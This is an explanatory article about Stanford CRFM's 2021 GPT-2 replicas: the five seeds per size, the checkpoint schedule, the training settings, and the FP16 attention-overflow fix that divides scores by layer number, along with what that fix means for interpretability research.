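# The Stanford GPT-2 replicas: five seeds, two sizes and hundreds of checkpoints per run

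## What are the Stanford GPT-2 replicas, and why was GPT-2 trained again?

The Stanford GPT-2 replicas are ten language models that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in August 2021 as part of a project named Mistral. Five have the design of GPT-2 small and five that of GPT-2 medium, both built by OpenAI in 2019. The five models of each size differ in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Stanford CRFM saved 610 copies of each model during training. The project is unrelated to Mistral AI, the Paris company behind the Mistral 7B model. Former Meta and Google researchers founded that company in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023).

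GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most current language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that does come next. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and a width of 768, and the next, GPT-2 medium, has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The paper put them at 117 and 345 million parameters, but OpenAI later corrected the counts to 124 and 355 million, so both pairs of figures appear in the literature.

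Stanford trained its replicas from scratch, using GPT-2's architecture but not OpenAI's weights. The training data was OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus that OpenAI had used and kept private. A difference between a replica and OpenAI's model can therefore come from the data or the training settings as well as from chance. Comparing the five replicas of one size with each other comes much closer to isolating the effect of chance.

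### The parts of the model

GPT-2 carries a vector at every token position. The vector's length, called the model's width, is 768 numbers in the small model and 1,024 in the medium one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream is a communication channel between layers and does no processing itself. Layer 9 can use what layer 2 added, unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

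Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part (an MLP). The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The attention score for the current token and an earlier one is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. The head divides the scores by the square root of its internal dimension and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For example, if there were only two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, they would receive about 88 and 12 percent of the attention. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by learned weights, and adds it to the current token's residual stream.

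Some heads have a recognisable function. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and its units are the neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study that relies on the replicas, give the form of a single neuron. Write **x** for the (normalised) residual stream, **w** for the neuron's input weights and *b* for a learned constant, its bias. The neuron's activation is then

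*a* = GeLU(**w** · **x** + *b*), where GeLU(*z*) = *z* Φ(*z*)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For strongly negative *z* the result is close to zero, and for strongly positive *z* it is close to *z* itself, so the neuron is roughly off or on to some degree. When it is on, it adds *a* times a second learned vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. A neuron can thus be studied from either end: which texts activate it, or what its output does to later layers and to the prediction. Each feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. That makes 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small and 98,304 in GPT-2 medium.

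A training run begins with random weights, which the computer draws from a random-number generator. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed gives the same draws. A seed can also control other choices, such as the order of the training data. In *The MultiBERTs*, a similar release for the language model BERT, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) varied both this order and the starting weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights after a given number of updates, or training steps. It is a complete model that anyone can load and run, though it has had less training than the final one.

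### What one finished model leaves open

OpenAI published one finished model per size. It did not publish the training corpus, and according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, it did not disclose the training duration or the exact details of training either. Researchers still often use GPT-2 small for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a network performs by examining its parts, because the model takes little compute to run and is easy to analyze. A typical result is a circuit, which is a handful of attention heads or neurons, and the weights connecting them, that jointly carry out some task.

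A researcher who finds such a circuit in GPT-2 small still has to ask whether transformers trained on web text tend to develop it or whether it arose by chance in one training run at OpenAI. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between the artifact, which is a single trained model, and the procedure that produced it (architecture, data, initialisation, loss function). An experiment on one model supports conclusions about that artifact but is much weaker evidence about the procedure, because running the procedure again would produce a different model. With one model per size, the researcher has a sample of one, and more tests on the same model don't make the sample larger.

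Results from Pythia, a later family of language models, show that this worry is justified. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the smaller Pythia models, each trained with several seeds, to study how a model tells apart the senses of an ambiguous word. The runs of the smallest model, Pythia-14M, were trained on the same tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They improved at the task in very similar ways, but the attention heads that mattered most for it were in different layers from run to run. A researcher with only one of these runs could have reported the layer as part of the finding, and would have been wrong about the others.

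Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, concludes that a claim about a mechanism has to specify which of its properties should carry over: its function, its position, when it develops in training, its relations to other parts, or its geometry in weight space. Trott then tested position and timing on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. In all four sizes, the heads tended to emerge around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position varied considerably more. Both results come from simple or narrow tasks in small models, so they do not establish how much of a circuit in GPT-2 would reappear with a new seed. They do show that one property of a mechanism can carry over even when another does not.

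A finished model also doesn't show how it developed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this matters because explaining what a part of a model does is separate from explaining why the model developed it, and most interpretability work does only the first. They give induction heads as an example of what the training history can add. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, early in training, and that the model's ability to learn from its context rises at the same time. This timing was evidence of a link between the two that the final weights alone could not have provided.

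A network's training history can also show that an interpretation is wrong. Neurons that respond to only one output class are easy to understand, so researchers once had high hopes for them. Later work showed that these neurons harm the network's performance, and then, as Biderman and colleagues recount, that they are left over from early training. Someone who inspected only the finished network would naturally have assumed that they helped it work.

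By their account, when someone identifies a circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers usually still don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in training. The replicas make it possible to check all three.

### The universality hypothesis

The question about accidents relates to a broader conjecture, the universality hypothesis. It is the last of three claims that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed, and labelled speculative, in *Zoom In*, an essay about networks that classify images. The first is that networks are built from features, meaning directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons) that respond to some property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand. The third is the universality hypothesis itself: "Analogous features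 and circuits form across models and tasks."

Their evidence was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had found neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. In several architectures they had also found another low-level type, which responds to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They warned that two neurons in different networks may be highly correlated and still represent different things. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated on most photographs. A proper demonstration would require establishing what a feature is, then showing that the same feature arises in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours.

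Whether work on one model is useful for the next depends on whether universality holds. Olah and colleagues compare the situation to anatomy in a world where every species had completely unrelated organs, in which people would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up entries when a new model arrives. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues add that months of manual work on the details of one circuit make sense if the circuit recurs in other models, but if every model is different at that level, the effort is better spent on automated methods and coarser descriptions.

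Retraining also matters outside interpretability. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating circuits found in a model trained on disease-specific data as an account of the disease, unless the same circuits appear when the model is retrained from different starting weights.

The hypothesis, as worded in 2020, is hard to test because "analogous" can mean almost anything. Gurnee and colleagues separate four readings. Two networks may produce the same outputs for the same inputs (functional universality), reach them by the same steps (algorithmic), hold the same information in their internal representations (representational), or contain individual components that do the same specialised job (implementation). They tested the last reading, which is very demanding, by looking for neurons in different replicas that activate on the same inputs. Even if few neurons match,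 the runs may still share information or algorithms but spread them over neurons differently.

They varied the seed because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If so, the similarity between runs that differ only in seed should be a rough upper limit on the similarity between models that also differ in architecture or data. This seems to me a reasonable working assumption.

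Neurons have a practical advantage for such a comparison because they are already part of the model. Many researchers now prefer to look for features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into a larger set of more readable components. But the features an autoencoder finds depend on its own random seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers train the same autoencoder design on the same data with different seeds, often fewer than half of the features agree, and that frequent and clear features are the most stable. Anyone who uses autoencoders to compare two language models therefore has to separate differences between the models from differences between the autoencoders.

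### Why Stanford trained GPT-2 again

According to its 2021 announcement, CRFM trained GPT-2 again more for reproducibility than to test any one hypothesis. Companies had trained very large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and Naver's HyperCLOVA. As far as the team knew, many of these models, especially the large ones, had come without training code, data sources or complete implementation details. That made it hard for outsiders to study what the models could do and how to use them safely.

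EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had already released GPT-Neo and GPT-J openly, and both were far larger than anything Stanford was about to train. The Stanford team valued this work but, besides its concern about secrecy, thought that existing efforts concentrated on producing useful artifacts and paid less attention to how they are made. It wanted a systematic study of how people develop and train these models, including how the training data affects the result and how to keep training stable on different kinds of hardware. The code was meant to be simple enough for colleagues in fields such as law and social science to run, and flexible enough for a researcher to modify within a day to try out an idea. The team said that having the biggest model or the fastest code was not its initial aim.

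The complaint concerned very large models, but the largest replica has 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's size. CRFM acknowledged that some behaviour, such as in-context learning, seemed out of reach for smaller models, and hoped that its code would eventually scale. The modest size did allow CRFM to complete ten runs, with hundreds of checkpoints each.

The team published all of them partly because training GPT-2 had been harder than they had hoped. Some runs crashed for reasons nobody could identify at first, and the experience persuaded the team that large-scale training still needed a lot of research. They released the runs to support work on training dynamics, "especially across randomness", and also published the logs of the failed runs.

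## What exactly was trained and released, and how is it used?

Each of the ten replicas has a name and a seed. The small runs share their names with television series, such as *Caprica* and *The Expanse*, and the medium runs with Tolkien characters. The five names in each size start with the letters a to e. Interpretability papers often give only this letter, as does TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models, which lists the small run *Alias* as `stanford-gpt2-small-a`. The README for the project's code, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral*, lists the seeds, and each repository name on Hugging Face, which hosts the models, ends with the run's seed.

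| Run | Size | Seed | Letter | Repository on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias | small | 21 | a | alias-gpt2-small-x21 |
| battlestar | small | 49 | b | battlestar-gpt2-small-x49 |
| caprica | small | 81 | c | caprica-gpt2-small-x81 |
| darkmatter | small | 343 | d | darkmatter-gpt2-small-x343 |
| expanse | small | 777 | e | expanse-gpt2-small-x777 |
| arwen | medium | 21 | a | arwen-gpt2-medium-x21 |
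| beren | medium | 49 | b | beren-gpt2-medium-x49 |
| celebrimbor | medium | 81 | c | celebrimbor-gpt2-medium-x81 |
| durin | medium | 343 | d | durin-gpt2-medium-x343 |
| eowyn | medium | 777 | e | eowyn-gpt2-medium-x777 |

Both sizes use the same five seeds, but there is no reason to expect a neuron in alias to correspond to the neuron with the same number in arwen. The two models' weight matrices have different shapes, so the same random numbers end up in different places.

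### The training recipe

Stanford CRFM's *Training*, a page of the project's documentation, reproduces the log of a demonstration run from June 2021 with the default settings for GPT-2 small. Each training step uses 512 sequences of text. The demonstration ran on a single GPU, which processed four sequences at a time and added up the gradients from 128 batches before each weight update.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during a warm-up of 4,000 steps and then falls in a straight line to zero. At step *t* it is

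0.0006 × *t* / 4,000 during the warm-up, and

0.0006 × (400,000 − *t*) / 396,000 afterwards.

This matches the log, which records a rate of 0.00000015 at the first step. The optimizer is Adam, with averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls the weights towards zero. If the gradient's length exceeds 1, the code scales the gradient down to length 1. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers.

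The demonstration took 43 seconds per step, and its progress bar showed almost 4,800 hours remaining, or about 200 days. A real run therefore has to spread the 512 sequences over many GPUs. The code in Stanford CRFM's *training_args.py* uses the number of GPUs to calculate how many batches each one must accumulate, so the number of sequences per step stays the same on different hardware.

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the total is easy to work out:

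512 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens per step

524,288 × 400,000 ≈ 210 billion tokens per run

The log covers only the small size, but the same total probably applies to the medium runs. They also lasted 400,000 steps, and a comment in Stanford CRFM's *Source code for src.corpora.indexer* describes sequences of about 1,024 tokens and batches of up to 512 as typical for the project.

OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, so each run went through the corpus about 23 times. The first pass took roughly 17,200 steps, and the remaining 95 percent of training repeated the same text. New text therefore cannot have caused a change between, say, steps 100,000 and 300,000, though further repetition or the falling learning rate could have.

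### What the seed controls

The five replicas of each size very likely saw the same text in five different orders, because a run's seed appears to determine the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. In a version of the project's code newer than the replicas, Stanford CRFM uses the run's seed both as the general seed, which governs the starting weights, and as a separate seed for the data. The log from June 2021 has only the general seed, but Hugging Face's training software, on which Mistral builds, uses that seed to shuffle the data when there is no separate one.

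If so, a difference between two replicas may come from the starting weights, the data order or both, and comparing the replicas can't show which. The Pythia-14M runs described earlier are better for separating these causes because they were trained on the same tokens in the same order. The combination is less of a problem for testing the universality hypothesis. A neuron that appears in all five runs despite changes in both is slightly stronger evidence for the hypothesis than one that appears despite a change in the starting weights alone.

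Anyone who trains additional seeds with the later code also has reason to check how it shuffles. Stanford CRFM's *Source code for src.corpora.tokenization_utils* contains a shuffler that reads the corpus in order and holds 10,000 sequences in memory. It repeatedly draws one of them at random and replaces it with the next sequence from the corpus. Ten thousand sequences are enough for only about 20 training steps, so two runs that rely on this shuffler would read the same part of the corpus at nearly the same time, whatever their seeds.

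### The checkpoints

Stanford CRFM saved the models often at the beginning of training and less often later. The schedule in the README gives the following numbers, where the last column follows from the 524,288 tokens per step:

| Training steps | Saved every | Checkpoints | Tokens between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 10 steps | 10 | 5 million |
| 100 to 2,000 | 50 steps | 38 | 26 million |
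| 2,000 to 20,000 | 100 steps | 180 | 52 million |
| 20,000 to 400,000 | 1,000 steps | 380 | 524 million |

This adds up to 608 checkpoints, or 609 with the untrained model at step 0. The announcement gives 610 and the README gives 600, presumably rounded. The sample settings in Stanford CRFM's *Configuration* also save every second step up to step 10, which would make 613. These differences are too small to affect any analysis, but they explain why papers give different numbers.

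More than a third of the checkpoints fall within the first 20,000 steps, which make up 5 percent of training. This helps researchers study when a mechanism forms. For example, if the replicas develop at the pace of the Pythia models that Trott studied, heads that attend to the previous token would appear around step 4,000, and researchers could date their appearance to within 100 steps. After step 20,000, checkpoints are ten times as far apart. The step-0 checkpoint provides a baseline. If some measure of similarity between two runs is as high at step 0 as at the end, training did not produce the similarity.

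### Loading a checkpoint

Each run has its own repository on Hugging Face, and each checkpoint is a branch, a separately named version of the repository's files. For example, the branch for battlestar at step 300,000 is named checkpoint-300000. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* gives commands for copying one branch with Git, a version-control program. In Python, a user can instead pass the branch name to Hugging Face's loading function as the "revision". Without a branch name, the function loads the final model. The configuration file that comes with the weights turns on the altered attention computation that Stanford used to train the replicas, so software that ignores this file can give wrong results.

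A full checkpoint takes up 1.8 gigabytes for a small run and 4.9 for a medium one. The 610 checkpoints from each of the ten runs total between 20 and 22 terabytes, depending on how one counts a gigabyte, and Stanford CRFM put the total at 22. The weights are only a small part of this. The weights file is 261 megabytes in Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* and 735 in its *arwen-gpt2-medium-x21*. Most of the rest is probably the optimizer's internal state, which people need only to continue training from that point. A researcher who wants to examine every checkpoint without training it further needs only about 3 terabytes.

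Hosting so much data without download limits was expensive, so in August 2021 the team made only a small subset public and offered the full set to anyone who asked. The other checkpoints followed in early 2022, eowyn's on January 31 and alias's on February 2.

The history of Stanford CRFM's *eowyn-gpt2-medium-x777* also shows a possible problem with results from the first half of 2022. The team seems to have uploaded the checkpoints in alphabetical order, which put step 99,000 last, and it did not update the default version to step 400,000 until June 20. Anyone who downloaded eowyn before then without choosing a branch probably got a model only a quarter of the way through training.

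### Logs, documentation and test results

Stanford also released the training logs through Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments. The logs include the loss, the size of the gradient before and after shrinking, the size of the activations in each layer, and timing data. Stanford included the logs of failed runs, which is unusual. Someone whose own run has just collapsed can use them to see what other collapses looked like, while a finished model shows only which settings worked.

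The model pages have much less information. In Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for alias-gpt2-small-x21*, the fields for the description and downstream uses read "More information needed". The card lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

The code can also test a model while it trains. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, the tests include LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tests measure perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The announcement shows the results for the ten models in a figure but does not discuss them.

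### Why papers give different sizes for the same model

The literature contains at least five parameter counts for GPT-2 small and as many for GPT-2 medium. All of them describe the same two designs:

| Small | Medium | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 117M | 345M | OpenAI's original figures, later corrected |
| 124M | 355M | every trained weight |
| 85M | 302M | the layers only, without the token and position vectors |
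| 137M | 380M | every trained weight plus the attention masks |
| 163M | 406M | every trained weight, with the token matrix counted twice |

Stanford CRFM's announcement uses the corrected figures, but a 2023 benchmark table from Stanford still labels a model with GPT-2's architecture with the old figure, "345M".

The counts of 137 and 380 million come from the way Hugging Face's software stored the models. Each layer had an attention mask, a fixed table of 1,024 × 1,024 entries that prevents a token from attending to later ones. Training never changes the mask, but it was stored in the same file as the weights, so automatic tools counted it. DEV.co's *gpt2-medium*, for example, is listed with 379,988,992 parameters. Subtracting 24 masks of 1,048,576 entries leaves 354,823,168, the usual 355 million. The alias file's size on Hugging Face, 261 megabytes, also fits this explanation. At two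 bytes each, 124.4 million weights take up 249 megabytes, and 12 masks at one byte per entry add almost 13, which matches the total after rounding.

The largest parameter counts include one matrix twice. GPT-2 uses this matrix to turn tokens into vectors and again, after the last layer, to convert the final vector into scores for the next token. Software that stores it as two separate matrices counts 39 million extra parameters for the small model and 51 million for the medium one.

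### What became of the code

In 2021 the team planned a second version of Mistral that would be faster and could train other kinds of models, such as BERT and T5, and it wanted to eventually merge the code into Hugging Face's library. The library adopted at least one part, the changes to the attention computation, as optional settings, according to Stanford CRFM's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face*. CRFM later moved to other software. It trained BioMedLM, a biomedical language model, with code from the company MosaicML in 2022, and released a new codebase of its own in June 2023.

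Hall, Zhou and Liang present this successor in *Levanter*. They built it on JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, and used it to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, about 19 times the size of the largest replica. Its GPT-2 implementation still includes what they call the "Mistral stability trick".

Levanter's main advance over Mistral is that its training runs are reproducible bit for bit. The same code and data on the same hardware configuration give exactly the same model, even if the run stops and resumes several times. This is not guaranteed if the run resumes on a different number of machines. Fixing the seed is not normally enough to make two runs identical, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps.

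Hall and colleagues illustrate the benefit of exact repetition with a sudden spike in the loss. A researcher who suspects a bug can change the code and train again from before the spike. Without exact repetition, the spike might disappear by chance, so the researcher can't tell whether the change fixed it. Exact repetition would also have reduced the replicas' storage problem. With Levanter, a team can keep fewer checkpoints and recreate any step in between by training again from the nearest earlier one. The Mistral code didn't guarantee exact repetition, so the replicas' unsaved steps probably can't be recreated.

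## Why did GPT-2 training crash, and what fixed it?

Stanford's training runs crashed because some attention scores became too large for the 16-bit numbers in which the GPUs computed them. The team fixed this by computing the scores in 32-bit arithmetic and dividing them by the layer number, two changes borrowed from other groups' code. The division is a permanent part of the replicas, so they compute attention differently from OpenAI's GPT-2, and software that leaves out the division gives wrong results.

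### Overflow in 16-bit arithmetic

FP16, the 16-bit format Stanford used, has one bit for a number's sign, five for its exponent and ten for its fraction. The largest finite number it can represent is 65,504, and a result clearly above this becomes infinity. The smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, and results far below it become zero. Developers accept these limits because 16-bit arithmetic is faster and takes less memory than 32-bit arithmetic. In mixed-precision training, the GPUs do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits, but the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so it doesn't lose small updates.

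Gradients are often tiny, and FP16 rounds a gradient of 0.00000001 to zero. Loss scaling prevents this. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor, the loss scale, before computing the gradients, so every gradient grows by the same factor. A loss scale of 65,536 turns 0.00000001 into about 0.00066, which FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradients by the loss scale before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the software skips the update and lowers the loss scale, usually by half. After a long stretch without an overflow, it raises the scale again.

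Loss scaling does not help if the overflow happens in the forward pass, the part of each training step in which the model makes its predictions. The model computes its attention scores there, before the loss is scaled. To compute the softmax, software usually subtracts the largest score from every score. If the largest score is infinite, this means subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined. The result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to the loss and the gradients. The software then skips the update and lowers the loss scale, but the weights haven't changed, so similar text causes the same overflow. The loss scale keeps falling and the model stops learning.

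It doesn't take enormous vectors to reach the limit. In both sizes of GPT-2, each attention head works with queries and keys of 64 numbers. If every entry of a query and a key is 32, their dot product is

64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536,

which is just over the limit, so FP16 turns it into infinity. The attention formula also divides the score by √64, or 8, but doing so afterwards is too late, since infinity divided by 8 is still infinity. If the software divides the query by 8 first, its entries are 4, and the product is

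64 × 4 × 32 = 8,192,

which fits easily. The two orders are equivalent on paper, but only one of them works in FP16. The standard attention function in Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, on which Stanford built Mistral, multiplies first and divides afterwards.

### How the team found the cause

Stanford CRFM expected that large transformers could be unstable and took the usual precautions, such as a learning-rate warm-up and settings from papers and public code. The runs still crashed, at different points in training.

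The first good clue came from the logs of activation sizes in every layer, which showed that attention scores in some runs grew until they overflowed. The problem was worse in larger models, although Stanford CRFM also documented crashes in GPT-2 small. The team searched its code for mistakes and consulted other groups at Stanford, but nobody found anything obvious. However, the team knew that the model trained properly in full precision, with 32-bit numbers throughout, and frequently failed in mixed precision, so the number format was a much more likely cause than the data or the model's design.

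People outside Stanford mainly suggested different hyperparameters. The team tried changing the learning rate, the Adam optimizer's two averaging constants (beta1 and beta2), and the weight decay, but none of this helped. Values from published papers were less useful than one might expect because implementations differ in small ways, such as whether they divide before or after the dot product, so a learning rate that works in one codebase may not work in another.

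Training entirely in 32 bits would have avoided the crashes, but at the cost of the speed and memory savings. Another candidate was bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit numbers (FP32). Stanford CRFM considered it better for stability in theory, but the team's software did not support it at the time. Bfloat16 gets its range by giving up precision:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 8,192 |
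|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 8 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 64 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.001 |

### Two fixes from other groups' code

The team read the code of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, two projects that had trained large models successfully. At first it found nothing relevant in either. But GPT-Neo imported its attention function from another library, Mesh-TensorFlow, where the team noticed an option, on by default, that computes attention scores in 32-bit precision.

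Switching to 32 bits removes the overflow completely. Queries and keys in FP16 have no entry above 65,504, so the dot product of two 64-number vectors can't exceed 64 × 65,504², or about 275 billion. FP16 can't hold a number that large, but it is well within the FP32 limit. The extra precision also matters. Just above 8,192, FP16 can represent only every eighth whole number, so scores of 8,192 and 8,195 would round to the same value and receive equal attention, when the correct split is about 5 to 95 percent. Dividing before the product, without switching to 32 bits, would not have fixed this rounding problem.

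Megatron-LM also used 32-bit arithmetic, and it scaled the scores down by the number of the layer. The details are visible in a copy of the code hosted by ORNL, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Write *d* for the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2) and *l* for the layer number, counting from 1. The code does the following:

1. It divides the query and the key by √(*l*√*d*) each, so their dot product is smaller by a factor of *l*√*d*.
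2. It converts the resulting scores from 16 to 32 bits.
3. It multiplies the scores by *l*, which undoes the division by layer number.
4. It applies the softmax and converts the result back to 16 bits.

In layer 12, for example, the 16-bit score is a twelfth of its true size, so the true score can be 12 times as large before anything overflows. The code switches to 32 bits before restoring the full size, so the heads attend to the same tokens as they would without the scaling, apart from rounding. The first version of the change applied the softmax to the wrong variable, and a one-line correction in ORNL's copy made it use the restored scores.

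After adopting both ideas, the Stanford team could reliably train GPT-2 small and medium on varying numbers of GPUs. But Stanford CRFM was unhappy that the knowledge had been so hard to find. Other groups had evidently solved the same problem, yet the solution was in a default setting of a library that GPT-Neo happened to import. The GPT-3 paper didn't mention which number format OpenAI had used. The next group could therefore run into the same crashes.

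### Why the replicas are not quite GPT-2

Hugging Face's library includes Stanford's changes as two options for GPT-2, both of which are off by default, according to its documentation. Stanford CRFM's configuration file for celebrimbor, one of the medium runs, turns both on.

With the first option, `reorder_and_upcast_attn`, Hugging Face's code converts the query and key to 32 bits, multiplies them and applies the scaling in a single operation, and keeps the scores in 32 bits until after the softmax. A model gives the same results with or without this option, except for rounding and overflow.

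The second option, `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`, changes the model itself. It divides the scores by the layer number, but unlike Megatron-LM, Hugging Face's code never multiplies them back. They go into the softmax in their reduced form. The attention weights in layer *l* are thus

softmax(**q** · **k** / √*d*) in OpenAI's GPT-2 and in Megatron-LM, and

softmax(**q** · **k** / (*l*√*d*)) in the replicas,

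where **q** is the query and **k** the key. The divisor rises from 8 in the first layer to 96 in the last layer of a small replica and 192 in the last layer of a medium one. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) confirms this reading. The library's code for the Stanford models includes the same extra divisor and doesn't undo it before the softmax either.

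Stanford's announcement mentions Megatron-LM's division but not the later multiplication. The team may have missed that step or left it out on purpose. In Megatron-LM, the division prevents overflow in a 16-bit calculation, but the replicas compute their scores in 32 bits, where overflow is impossible. The division probably slows the growth of the scores instead, because the same change in a query or key changes the score less in a deep layer than in an early one.

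The division does not limit what a replica can learn. A head in layer 12 can produce the same attention weights as one in OpenAI's model if its queries are 12 times as large, or if its queries and keys are each about 3.5 times as large. But training has to produce these larger vectors, and weight decay works against that. Heads in the deeper layers may therefore take longer to learn to concentrate on single tokens than they would in an ordinary GPT-2, or may concentrate on them less strongly. Measuring the size of this effect would require otherwise identical training runs without the division.

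All five replicas of one size have the same divisors, so the division doesn't distort comparisons between them. Comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-2 are harder because the attention formula differs, as well as the data and the training settings. Large query and key weights in a late layer of a replica may simply compensate for the division, so a fair comparison between layers has to divide the scores computed from these weights by the layer number first.

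### What happens when software leaves out the division

The division adds no weights to the model, so a replica's weights fit perfectly into ordinary GPT-2 code. The program loads them and produces text without any error message, but the scores in layer *l* are *l* times too large. Take a head that should have scaled scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, and so give them about 88 and 12 percent of its attention:

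| Layer | Scores without the division | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 and 0 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 and 0 | 99.8% |
| 12 | 24 and 0 | over 99.99999% |

The first layer works correctly. In later layers, heads that should combine information from several tokens increasingly copy from only one, and each layer also receives the errors of the layers before it. A researcher could easily mistake these errors for a property of the replicas.

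Hugging Face's own library had this fault until early 2026. Besides its standard attention function, the library supports faster ones, such as SDPA, which is built into PyTorch, and FlashAttention, which avoids storing the full table of scores. Hugging Face's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* explains that the GPT-2 code didn't pass the scaling factor to these functions, so they left out the division by layer number without warning, even when the configuration file correctly turned it on. Anyone who ran a replica with SDPA or FlashAttention in an affected version was therefore using a different model from the one Stanford had trained. A new model trained in this way with the option on would have learned without the division and would need to run without it.

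The standard function, which users select with the setting "eager", did apply the division. Older results from the faster functions can therefore be checked easily by running the same text through both versions and comparing the loss. TransformerLens has its own attention code and did not depend on the faulty part of the library. However, none of the tests in its May 2026 test report ran the line that applies the extra divisor, so those tests would not detect a later change that broke it.

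A replica can also run in software that lacks the option if each layer's query weights and biases are first divided by the layer number. The ordinary formula then gives the right scores. In Hugging Face's format, the query weights are the first third of a combined matrix for queries, keys and values, and the query biases are the first third of the matching bias vector. The converted model needs the option off, or the software will divide twice.

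### The low loss scales

The fixes ended the crashes, but Stanford CRFM warned that many of the runs might still have "structural flaws", because the loss scale was noticeably lower in some than in others. All the runs had converged, and the team didn't know whether other groups' models showed the same pattern or whether it made any difference to users.

A low loss scale means that gradients overflowed whenever the software tried a higher one, so at least some gradients in that run were unusually large. A low scale also makes small gradients more likely to round to zero. FP16 can represent a gradient of 10⁻¹¹ at a loss scale of 65,536, but the same gradient becomes zero at a scale of 1,024. A run with a low loss scale may therefore have lost some small gradients that another run kept.

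A low loss scale is weak evidence of a defect. The scale depends on the most extreme gradients, so a single part of the network can keep it low while the rest trains normally. Anyone can use Stanford's public logs to check whether runs with low loss scales are also unusual in other ways. Until someone has done so for a particular result, it is safer not to treat the five runs as equally healthy samples.

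### Growing attention scores since 2021

Stanford's team ended by asking whether bfloat16 would make the instability disappear and whether a change to the architecture could prevent it without making the model worse.

Bfloat16 removes the overflow, but not the growth in attention scores that leads to it. Each score is a dot product of two vectors that the model learns, so if both double in length, the score quadruples. Very large scores can also cause trouble without overflowing. If one score is far above the rest, the softmax gives almost all the attention to one token, and small changes to the weights barely affect this. The head then receives very little gradient to correct the problem.

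Rounding errors in low-precision training can also destabilize it, even when the number format covers a wide range. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao (2025) investigated why the loss sometimes explodes when FlashAttention is combined with 16-bit training. Rounding errors usually cancel out, but in the case they studied, the errors were biased in one direction. The attention computation also produced similar patterns repeatedly, so the errors accumulated in the weights. A small change to FlashAttention that removed the rounding bias made training stable.

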